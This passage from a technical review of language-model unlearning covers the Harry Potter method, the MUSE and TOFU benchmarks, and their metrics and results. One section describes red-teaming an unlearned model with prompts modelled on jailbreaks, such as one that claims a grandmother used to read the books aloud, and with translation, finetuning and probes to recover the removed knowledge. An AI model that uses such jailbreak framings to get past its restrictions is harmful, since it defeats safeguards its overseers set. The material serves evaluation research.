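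During finetuning, the model reads original names such as "Harry" but learns to predict what it would have predicted after reading replacements such as "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and things such as Hogwarts. It would be simpler to make the model treat "Harry" internally as if it were "Jon", but everything it knew about Harry would still be there under another name. A user could then write "Jon" instead of "Harry" in the prompt and translate the answer back.

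This causes trouble when a name occurs twice. If the original text reads "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model learns to continue with "Jon", so the character's name changes mid-sentence. Early versions of the unlearned model made this kind of mistake. Eldan and Russinovich responded by excluding the second and later appearances of a dictionary term in a block of text from the loss. They also lowered the probability of replacements for terms that had already appeared.

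Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a more direct remedy in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*. After the starting model predicts the next token for the renamed text, they move any probability it gave to the replacement name back to the original name. The model then learns to continue with the name "Harry" but to give him someone else's life story.

### Turning the predictions into training labels

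To combine the two approaches, Eldan and Russinovich divided the text into blocks of 512 tokens and processed each block twice. The starting model read the version with replacement names, and the reinforced model read the original. The logits then went into the same formula as before, except that the starting model's logits now came from the renamed text:

z_label = z_start(renamed) − α·ReLU(z_reinforced(original) − z_start(renamed))

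The token with the highest result became the training label for that position. Replacements can have more or fewer tokens than the original terms, so the program also had to track which positions in the two versions matched.

The combination can fix the example in which "Ron" won. When the starting model is given text about Jon instead of Harry, little in the text points to either friend, and its logits might be 3 for "Ron", 2 for "Hermione" and 7 for "his". The reinforced model still gives 10 to "Ron", 11 to "Hermione" and 6.8 to "his". The formula therefore lowers "Ron" to −32 and "Hermione" to −43, while "his" stays at 7 and becomes the label.

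In this case the renamed text would have been enough, because "his" was already the more likely word. The reinforced model matters more when a passage alludes to the books without using a term from the dictionary. "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was" contains no name to replace, yet the starting model is likely to continue with "Harry Potter". Finetuning on labels from the reinforced-model formula made that answer much less likely.

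Eldan and Russinovich then finetuned the starting model on the original text, with these labels in place of the actual next tokens. In one example block, the label for "Harry" in "said Harry" is "Jack", and later the label for "wands" in "directed their wands" is "gaze". Because "Hermione" and "Ron" appear earlier in the same passage, the model learns to give an ordinary continuation in the contexts that used to elicit content from the books.

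The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the novels and one million tokens of synthetic text, such as discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-like entries about the books. The synthetic text may have been more useful than its size suggests, because *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) later found that generated textbook-style chapters about Harry Potter worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels.

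The finetuning was short, but the published details are not fully consistent. Eldan and Russinovich write that roughly 150 gradient steps were enough, but they report results only up to 120 steps, and the settings they list imply about 95 steps for their two passes over the data. They give two figures for the computation, one GPU-hour and two GPU-hours, and neither clearly includes the three passes needed to train the reinforced model.

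### How much the model's answers changed

After finetuning, the model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director". It named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends, and wrote that Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball. Eldan and Russinovich argue that unlearning did not cause this tendency to invent answers, because Llama 2 already tended to do so when asked about unfamiliar people. If so, a model retrained without the books would also invent answers.

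Eldan and Russinovich defined two familiarity scores to measure the change. For the completion-based score, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts from randomly chosen passages of the books, some with obvious references and others with subtle ones. GPT-4 then judged how much knowledge of the books each completion revealed. A name or detail unique to Harry Potter counted five times as much as a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt had not hinted at. Possible lucky guesses did not count. They do not explain how they scaled the total, so readers can use the score to see how far familiarity fell, but it is not a percentage of prompts. They also found that GPT-4 judged inaccurately and checked the final model's completions by hand.

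The probability-based score used 30 prompts whose next token would reveal knowledge of the books. Eldan and Russinovich sorted the likely next tokens by hand into generic ones and ones specific to Harry Potter. The score is the total probability the model gives to the Harry Potter tokens, averaged over the prompts.

They also ran seven standard tests of general ability. The two ARC tests and OpenBookQA contain science questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The other three test common sense. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, in PIQA it chooses between ways of doing a physical task, and in WinoGrande it works out which person or thing a sentence refers to. The last column of the table gives the results for a model unlearned with the dictionary alone.

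| Measure | Starting model | After 20 steps | After 120 steps | Dictionary alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | same as full method |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 | not reported |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
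| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

The model's completion-based familiarity with Harry Potter fell by 86% in the first 20 finetuning steps, while the average of the seven general scores hardly changed. The next 100 steps removed most of the remaining familiarity and lowered that average by 1.4 percentage points. This loss is small, but the seven tests cannot detect every side effect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) found that the unlearned model was slightly vaguer and less accurate when it completed text about other named subjects.

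Token probabilities show that some associations lasted longer than others. One prompt describes Harry climbing the headmaster's tower to talk to someone and ends with "Professor". The starting model divided all its probability between the first pieces of "Dumbledore" (72%) and "McGonagall" (28%), and both fell to zero, to four decimal places, within 40 finetuning steps. Another prompt mentions a Defence Against the Dark Arts class and ends with "he felt the scar on his". The starting model put all its probability on "forehead". After 120 steps, "hand" was the most likely next word, at 62%, but "forehead" still had 19%.

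Eldan and Russinovich had no retrained version of Llama 2 to compare with these results. They repeated the experiment on Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model trained only on synthetic text, after adding the books to its training data. The original Phi-1.5, which had not been trained on the books, could have served as a comparison, but they report only that the results were qualitatively similar to those for Llama 2 and give no figures.

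### Why the method needs both parts

The reinforced model alone was not enough. Completion-based familiarity never dropped "by more than a factor of 0.3" under any settings Eldan and Russinovich tried. If this means a fall of 30%, the score stayed at 0.20 or higher. If it means a fall to 30% of the original value, the score stayed at 0.087 or higher, still more than ten times the 0.007 that the full method reached. The unlearned model also failed to forget the answers to basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The starting model was already nearly certain of these answers, which left little difference between it and the reinforced model for the formula to use.

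The dictionary alone did much better. With the right settings it reached the same familiarity score as the full method, but the average of the seven general scores fell by 3.1 points, about twice as much as with the full method, and WinoGrande fell by more than 5. The reinforced model therefore mainly reduced the damage to other abilities for the same measured forgetting. This is why Liu and colleagues could leave the reinforced model out when they re-implemented the method and still treat renaming as the main source of the unlearning.

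### Leaks, distinctive names and non-fiction

The unlearned model still leaked a few facts. When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts first, though it attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series by another author. It also retained the word "Mudblood", the insult for wizards with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich point out that someone could learn all the leaked facts from Wikipedia without reading the novels. They suspect these facts survived because the forget set did not cover parts of the Harry Potter world outside the books, such as merchandise and the theme park.

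The method can also remove too much. A publisher might want the text of the novels removed but not object if the model retains what an encyclopaedia says about them. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that unlearning may remove both, and suggest finetuning the model afterwards on whatever it should retain. They assume this would be easy and report no test of it. It would also work only if the model could relearn the encyclopaedia article without recovering the rest of the books.

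A more basic limit is that Harry Potter is unusually easy to turn into a dictionary of terms and replacements. The books have many invented words and distinctive names, and GPT-4 already knew them well enough to find replacements. Preliminary experiments suggested that GPT-4 could do the task without already knowing the text, and Eldan and Russinovich speculate that a program could find unusual expressions by counting how often short word sequences occur. But they doubt the approach would work for non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and often conveys ideas or cultural perspectives. For instance, an economics textbook explains supply and demand in words that appear in many other texts, and replacing those words would not produce the predictions of a model that had never learned the idea.

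The approach has had more success with non-fiction that revolves around names. Liu and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 forget up to 100 lesser-known people with Wikipedia pages. They averaged the model's predictions over 20 replacement names instead of using one. With a single replacement, the model may learn one false birthplace as confidently as it knew the true one. Averaging spreads the probability over many birthplaces. For more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people, the model indicated that the information was unavailable. This reduces invented answers, but it may move the model further from a retrained one. In a separate test on invented authors, a single replacement name came closer to the retrained model, which also tended to favour particular wrong answers.

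Eldan and Russinovich also cautioned that their test prompts might miss knowledge that a more determined user could extract, for example by looking at the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. They compared checking an unlearned model to jailbreaking, in which people search for prompts that get around a model's restrictions. They therefore published the model's weights and invited others to try to recover what it had forgotten.

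## How much of Harry Potter was left?

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model Eldan and Russinovich released. Six of their eight tests used the completion-based familiarity score, for which a prompt begins a sentence about Harry Potter and the model adds 20 tokens. In one example, Ron accidentally casts a spell while he and Hermione are practising. The starting model, Llama-2-7B-chat, wrote that the spell made Hermione shrink. The unlearned model wrote that it opened a portal in the living room.

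Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the completions, weighted the grades as Eldan and Russinovich had, and divided the total by the number of completions. A model would score 1 if every completion contained a name or detail unique to the books. The unlearned model scored about 0.09, 77% below the starting model's score. Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity figures are not comparable because they used an older version of GPT-4 as the grader and checked the final model's completions by hand.

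### Trying to recover the missing knowledge

Finetuning in one language does not always carry over to others, so Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian. The unlearned model still scored below the starting model in both languages. But the starting model's score also dropped sharply in these languages, which limited how large the gap could be.

The next test used two prompts modelled on successful jailbreaks. One told the model that it knew everything about Harry Potter. The other asked for help on behalf of someone who was starting to forget the details of the books, which their grandmother used to read aloud. With these prompts, the unlearned model's score rose modestly, both in absolute terms and relative to the starting model. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) later used automated questioning to draw Harry Potter references out of models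 unlearned with the same method.

Lynch and colleagues also put the first few lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, before each prompt, and familiarity rose again. They had GPT-4 write the summaries and tried to keep the answers out of them. Some of the rise may still come from the summaries, since they mention names such as Voldemort that a model could reuse.

For the finetuning test, Lynch and colleagues trained the unlearned model on five-sentence excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about 10% of the series, its familiarity with Harry Potter was close to that of the original Llama 2. A copy of Llama 2 finetuned on the same sentences still scored higher. The test prompts required knowledge of the whole series, so the excerpts alone probably don't explain the recovery. But the researchers had no comparison model that had never seen the books, and such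 a model would also have learned something from 8,000 sentences.

Telling the starting model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its familiarity, but not as much as finetuning did.

### Why trivia questions gave a different result

The familiarity score favors Eldan and Russinovich's method. A completion earns a full point only if it contains a name or detail unique to the books, and the training labels replaced those same terms with ordinary words. A model trained to avoid writing "Hogwarts" will therefore get a low familiarity score even if its weights still encode what Hogwarts is.

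Lynch and colleagues also tested the models on 1,239 trivia questions created with GPT-4. In one version, the model chose between two answers by writing "A" or "B", so it never had to produce a distinctive term. The gap between the unlearned model and the starting model became much smaller. In the other version, the model wrote a short answer, such as the name of Harry's owl, and GPT-4 marked it. The unlearned model did better than the starting model on this version.

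Avoiding distinctive words cannot explain the second result, because many of the correct answers are distinctive words. Lynch and colleagues instead point to the format, since the finetuning changed how the model continues passages about Harry Potter, which is a different behaviour from answering a direct question. The "British actor, writer, and director" that Eldan and Russinovich quoted was a single answer and a poor guide to how the model would do on more than a thousand questions.

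The model's activations also still contained many of the answers. Lynch and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to identify which of two answers was correct. The easy questions had fairly implausible wrong answers, while the hard ones had wrong answers more closely related to Harry Potter. On easy questions, the probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the starting model, and they were more accurate than the starting model's written answers. On hard questions, the probes did slightly worse on the unlearned model than on the starting model, but they were still more accurate than the starting model's written answers. A second type of probe, trained without the correct answers, gave similar results on easy questions but was unreliable on hard ones.

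The hard questions are better evidence that the model retained information from the books. A probe might classify an easy wrong answer as false because it doesn't sound like Harry Potter, and a model could learn what Harry Potter sounds like from reviews or fan pages.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Eldan and Russinovich found little damage on general tests of science and common sense. Lynch and colleagues looked for collateral forgetting on subjects closer to Harry Potter, using about 50 prompts on each of five: English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films. Familiarity fell in four of the five, including English mythology and the making of the films.

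Shared vocabulary is a likely cause of the loss. Eldan and Russinovich's formula lowers the scores of words linked to the novels, but some of those words also belong in stories about Merlin, and accounts of the films constantly use the characters' names. A model retrained without the novels would still have learned about the films from other text. Compared with that model, the loss is damage, though a publisher might not mind it.

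### A benchmark with a retrained model

Lynch and colleagues could compare the unlearned model only with the model it came from. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a retrained model to the comparison in their benchmark, *MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation), which has one test based on books and one on news.

The Books test starts from ICLM-7B, a language model whose pretraining data did not include the Harry Potter novels. Lee and colleagues finetuned one copy on the novels and on articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki, and unlearning starts from this copy. They finetuned a second copy on the wiki articles alone to serve as the retrained model. Apart from chance in training, any difference between the two copies comes from the novels. The comparison would be less clean with Llama 2, because a copy finetuned only on the wiki might retain knowledge of the novels from pretraining.

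For the News test, Lee and colleagues collected BBC articles published after the release of Llama 2, so they could use Llama-2-7B in the same way. They randomly divided the articles into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that neither copy is trained on. The forget set has 0.8 million tokens, versus 1.1 million for the novels.

This design makes the comparison clean but the task somewhat artificial. The starting model learns the novels in five passes just before unlearning, whereas an ordinary model learns about Harry Potter from many sources over a long pretraining run. Success on MUSE may not carry over to knowledge learned during pretraining.

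### The six criteria and membership inference

The first criterion is verbatim memory. The model receives the opening of a passage from the forget set, and ROUGE-L measures how closely its continuation matches the real one. MUSE uses a version of the score that also penalises extra words in the model's output. The second criterion, knowledge memory, uses the same score to compare the model's answers with the correct ones on questions about the forget set, such as what Aunt Petunia tells her son. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts, and each correct answer appears word for word in its excerpt.

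The third criterion is privacy leakage, or whether someone can tell that the forget set was in the training data. This can matter even if the model reveals none of the text. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

An attempt to find out whether a particular text was in the training data is called membership inference. MUSE uses a method called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least likely tokens in a passage. Text that a model has trained on tends to contain fewer tokens that the model considers very unlikely. Lee and colleagues compare passages from the forget set with passages from the holdout set. They summarise the result as the AUC, which here is the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random holdout passage. A value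 of 0.5 means that the test cannot tell the two sets apart. The leakage score compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

On News, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. If every forget-set passage still looks more familiar to the unlearned model than the holdout passages do, its AUC is 0 and its leakage score is −100. If every forget-set passage looks less familiar, the AUC is 1 and the score is about +113. Both extremes reveal the forget set, because unnaturally unfamiliar text is also a sign that someone tried to remove it. The ideal score is zero, and Lee and colleagues accept anything between −5 and 5.

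The remaining criteria cover the developer's interests. Utility is the model's score on questions about the retain set, which in the Books test is the wiki articles. The last two measure how performance changes as the forget set grows and as removal requests arrive one after another.

### Results in 2024

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods, six of them based on gradient ascent or NPO. Another method, task vectors, finetunes a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The table gives the results on Books.

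| Model or method | Verbatim memory | Knowledge memory | Privacy leakage | Utility (wiki questions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
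| NPO + retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
| Simplified Harry Potter method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

The retrained model had never trained on the novels, but it still scored above zero on both memory measures because it could match some of the wording and answer some of the questions. Gradient ascent and NPO scored well below it on both measures, and without a retain loss or KL penalty they also destroyed the model's knowledge of the wiki. With a KL penalty, both came fairly close to the retrained model on memory but scored 40% to 50% lower on utility.

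The four methods with zero memory scores damaged the model quickly. Their results come from the end of the first pass over the novels, which would take only about 17 gradient steps at the batch size and text length that Lee and colleagues list. Stopping partway through that pass might have produced better models.

The last row tests a simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method, not the model they released. Lee and colleagues' version subtracts a reinforced model's predictions while the model is writing, with no dictionary of replacement names and no final finetuning. It largely stopped the model from reproducing the novels but barely reduced its ability to answer questions about them.

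No method achieved a privacy score within the accepted range on Books. On News, gradient ascent came closest with a leakage score of 5.2, but it left the model with zero utility. The two additions meant to protect the retain set caused opposite errors. With the ordinary retain loss, gradient ascent and NPO scored 108.1 and 105.8, a sign that they made the forget set look much too unfamiliar. With a KL penalty, they scored −96.1 and −95.8, little better than the starting model's −99.8.

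Lee and colleagues tested the last two criteria on News with gradient ascent, NPO and their variants. Utility fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and it tended to fall over four successive unlearning requests.

### Scores from 2026

Newer methods keep more of the wiki knowledge. Yang and colleagues used the Books test to compare their method, which combines an energy boundary with refusals, with NPO and SimNPO. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixes the weights of the starting model with those of two unlearned models, which avoids repeated tuning. Its best Books result came from applying this to an existing method, BS-T. *SAUL* (2026) and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) also change the weights through training. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) instead introduces GUARD-IT,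 which alters the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Model or method | Verbatim memory | Knowledge memory | Utility (wiki questions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model in MUSE | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model in MUSE | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| NPO | 10.4 | 12.9 | 37.4 |
| SimNPO | 1.3 | 22.1 | 42.0 |
| SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | 48.3 |
| Energy boundary with refusals | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.5 |
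| BS-T with mixed weights | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Attention smoothing | 5.3 | 28.6 | 62.5 |
| GUARD-IT | 10.6 | 0.5 | 69.6 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals for the starting and retrained models' utility on Books extend about six or seven points either way. Papers also report different results for nominally the same method. Lee and colleagues measured a verbatim score of 17.0 for NPO with a KL penalty, whereas *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports 54.4. The base model may also differ. *SAUL* names Llama-2-7B for the Books test, and if its experiments did use that model, the comparison loses much of the advantage of starting with a model that had not been trained on the novels.

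A memory score of zero also doesn't show that a model has forgotten only the novels. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* points out that MUSE does not measure fluency, so a model that writes gibberish can score zero too. It describes five older methods as collapsed because they scored zero on memory and between 0 and 52.7 on utility. That description is fair for the model with a utility score of 0 but too harsh for the one at 52.7, which must still answer many wiki questions sensibly. The energy-boundary method's zeros may also partly reflect its refusals.

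Attention smoothing comes closest to the retrained model on knowledge memory and has the highest utility of the training methods in the table. But its privacy score is −51.0, close to the −57.5 that Lee and colleagues measured before unlearning. Someone with passages from the novels could therefore still find strong signs that the model had trained on them. *SAUL* has a better privacy score, −16.7, but lower utility.

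Collateral forgetting is especially hard to avoid on Books because the novels and the wiki describe the same fictional world. *GROM* (2026) calculates its changes to the model's parameters directly, without gradient steps. It gave the retained text eight times as much weight on Books as on News, and reached a utility score of 65.6.

On News, two methods that steer activations and leave the weights unchanged nearly matched the retrained model on privacy. GUARD-IT had a leakage score of −1.0, and *Nullify* (2026) had −5.2. But GUARD-IT suppressed far more answers than retraining would, with a knowledge score of 0.7 compared with 33.1 for the retrained model. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) claims improvements on all six MUSE criteria for both Books and News, with smaller gains for larger forget sets and repeated requests than for memory and privacy.

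## How do invented authors test forgetting?

Researchers can rarely tell where a language model learned a fact about Harry Potter. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem in TOFU by making the facts up. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, and finetuned models on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method must then make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks) without forgetting the others.

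The invented authors stand in for private people. Maini and colleagues imagine someone who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them. They expect most deletion requests to come from such people, and they question what it would mean for a model to forget a former president.

The trial set of 50 authors that GPT-4 first invented was too uniform. Most were born in the 1970s, most had a "magical" writing style, and words such as "echoes" and "whispers" kept recurring in their book titles. A model could have guessed many of the answers without being trained on the profiles. Maini and colleagues therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations before GPT-4 wrote the profile, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

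Llama-2-7B learned about the authors in five passes over the questions. Its ROUGE-L recall, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. Because the authors are invented, the model could have learned about them only from this finetuning. A researcher can therefore make a true retrained model by finetuning a fresh copy of Llama 2 on only the authors it should keep. Lu and colleagues did this in about 20 minutes for the 10% task.

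The retrained model also shows how much a model can get right by guessing. In tests by Ji and colleagues, its answers about the omitted authors still scored 0.38 to 0.40 for overlap with the correct answers, about the same as Llama 2 before it was trained on any of the profiles. Part of this overlap comes from answers that repeat words from the question.

### Model utility

To measure what a model keeps, Maini and colleagues ask it about three subjects at increasing distance from the forget set: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. They compute three scores between 0 and 1 for each subject. The first is the probability of the correct answer. They average it per token for invented authors and compare it with the probabilities of other options for the other two subjects. The second is the word overlap. The third uses the truth ratio, explained below,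 and is higher when the model favours correct answers over wrong ones.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores:

U = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

An ordinary average could hide a serious failure. If eight scores are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-chat-7B before unlearning and the retrained model both had a utility of 0.62.

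### The truth ratio

The truth ratio measures how strongly a model favours a correct answer over similar wrong ones. One TOFU question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. During finetuning, the model read that she "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". It may have memorised that exact sentence, so the truth ratio uses a paraphrase: "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction." GPT-4 also wrote five wrong answers in the same form, such as one that ends in "Romance". The ratio is

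R = [(1/5) Σ P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)] / P(paraphrase | question)^(1/length)

The length is the number of tokens in each answer, so the ratio compares geometric means of token probabilities, which SimNPO also uses.

Suppose the starting model gives the paraphrase a mean token probability of 0.80 and the five wrong answers 0.52, 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.44 (these numbers are invented). The wrong answers average 0.48, so R is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. A model retrained without the Montenegro data might give the paraphrase 0.50 and the wrong answers an average of 0.55, for a ratio of 1.10. If unlearning went too far, the figures might be 0.10 and 0.40, and the ratio of 4 would be a sign that the model had learned to avoid the correct answer.

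A model can still know a lot when its ratio is fairly close to 1, because the answers share most of their words. For example, if 12-token answers differ only in the last token, and the model finds the correct ending a thousand times as likely as each wrong one, the ratio is still 0.56.

### Forget quality

A retrained model favours the correct answer to some questions by luck, so one ratio reveals little. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the ratios for the whole forget set. For any value x, let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and let F_R(x) be the same share for the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

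D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A low p-value means that the unlearned model still differs from the retrained one. Maini and colleagues preferred the truth ratio to the probability of an answer because retrained models that differ only in their random seed can give the same answer different probabilities. As a check, they compared models retrained without 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. On questions about authors whom neither model in a pair had read about, the p-values were high, as expected, ranging from 0.77 to 0.99.

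The p-value also depends on the number of questions. With n questions for each model, it falls below a chosen level α when

D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √(2/n)

At the usual 5% level, the first square root is 1.358. Rearranging the formula gives a p-value of about 2e^(−nD²) for a gap of size D.

| Task | Questions | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | p-value if the gap is 0.20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (2 authors) | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
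| 5% (10 authors) | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 10% (20 authors) | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

The same gap of 0.20 therefore passes easily on the 1% task and fails badly on the 10% task. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models, and with 40 questions it can miss a large one.

Ji and colleagues report p-values of 10⁻³, 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the three tasks for Llama-2-chat-7B before any unlearning. By the formula above, these correspond to gaps of about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.33. The 10% task has the smallest gap but by far the lowest p-value, so researchers cannot compare forget quality across tasks, though they could compare the gaps.

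The 1% task also allows only a few possible p-values, because with 40 questions the gap is always a multiple of 1/40. This may be why Llama-2-7B in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) both start the task with a forget quality of about 0.0013.

A model that writes gibberish can also pass the test. Maini and colleagues warn that such a model may assign equally low probabilities to correct and wrong answers, which gives truth ratios like those of a retrained model. For the 10% task, Lu and colleagues report an average truth ratio and treat higher values as better forgetting. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.74 and the retrained model 0.67, yet the gradient-ascent model's answers shared almost no words with the correct ones, even for authors it was supposed to remember.

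### The first results

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and training on replies such as "I don't know". None reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% task, which is the easiest to pass because it has few questions. The p-value never exceeded 0.01 for Llama-2-7B or 0.001 for Phi-1.5. Unlearning Phi-1.5 for ten passes instead of five did not help.

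On the larger tasks, some models reached a high forget quality, but only after becoming unusable. Models began to write gibberish after as few as two passes, even when training included retained authors. When asked about the career plans of an author called Raven Marais, one model began a sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running". With gradient difference and "I don't know" training, utility dropped sharply while forget quality rose. Utility then recovered and forget quality fell again, probably because the two parts of the loss conflicted.

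Ji and colleagues later got better results with similar methods on the 1% task, where gradient ascent reached a forget quality of 0.40 with a utility of 0.52. They trained for ten passes and reported the pass with the highest forget quality, which may explain part of the difference. A developer could not choose a pass this way without a retrained model for comparison. The result is also less impressive than it looks, because a p-value of 0.40 on 40 questions corresponds to a gap of about 0.20.

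### Which knowledge disappears first

Unlearning some of the invented authors did the most collateral damage to knowledge of the other invented authors. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget 10 authors, word overlap dropped sharply on both the forgotten and the retained authors. It fell less on real authors and hardly changed on world facts. Collateral forgetting was therefore greater for subjects that more closely resembled the forgotten authors. Retained invented authors resemble them closely, real authors somewhat less, and facts about geography hardly at all.

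Gradient difference trains on only some of the questions about retained authors, which may explain the losses among them. TOFU requires that the compute used for unlearning grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, so Maini and colleagues used one randomly chosen retained question for each forgotten one. On the 5% task, the model therefore saw at most 1,000 of the 3,800 retained questions over five passes.

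The scores did not always fall together. On questions about real authors, word overlap could drop while the probability of the correct answer stayed the same. A researcher who looked only at the written answers would then overestimate how much knowledge the model had lost. On the forget set, the same pattern would make a model seem to have forgotten more than it had.

### Progress on the 10% task

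NPO made it possible for a model to pass the 10% task and still work. The table gives Ji and colleagues' results for Llama-2-chat-7B, again from the training pass with the highest forget quality. Their own method, ULD, subtracts the logits of a small assistant model trained to remember the forget set.

| Model or method | Forget quality | Model utility | Word overlap on retained authors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
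| Starting model | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.009 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| ULD | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

With a retain loss, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.29, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.07. Utility fell from 0.62 to 0.53, but word overlap on the retained authors fell much further, from 0.98 to 0.41. A model can score about 0.38 without having read about an author. Model utility combines this overlap score with eight others, six of them about subjects further from the forget set, so even a harmonic mean can understate collateral forgetting of the retained authors.

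ULD did better on every measure, but it depended on extra training text. Ji and colleagues trained its assistant model to remember paraphrases of the forget set and to ignore altered, incorrect versions. Without this text, ULD's forget quality fell to 10⁻⁷. The truth ratio also compares a paraphrase with altered, incorrect answers, so ULD's training closely resembled the test. The extra text did not help the other methods, though, and it lowered the forget quality of NPO with a KL penalty from 0.07 to 0.0001.

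Later results are hard to add to this table. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) still uses Llama-2-7B-chat and the original forget-quality score to allow comparison. However, it takes its figures for older methods from Fan and colleagues' SimNPO paper and reports a single run of its own method. A single run is weak evidence, since Ji and colleagues found that NPO's forget quality on the 1% task was sensitive to the random seed.

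Lu and colleagues provide the most useful 2026 results for comparing models. They ran each method three times on the 10% task and included a retrained model, which an unlearned model should match in every column. Their method, DareU, uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a classifier does not attribute to the forgotten authors.

| Model or method | Llama-2-7B-chat: overlap, forgotten | Overlap, retained | Truth ratio | Qwen3-8B: overlap, forgotten | Overlap, retained | Truth ratio |
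|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Retrained model | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Gradient difference | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| "I don't know" | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
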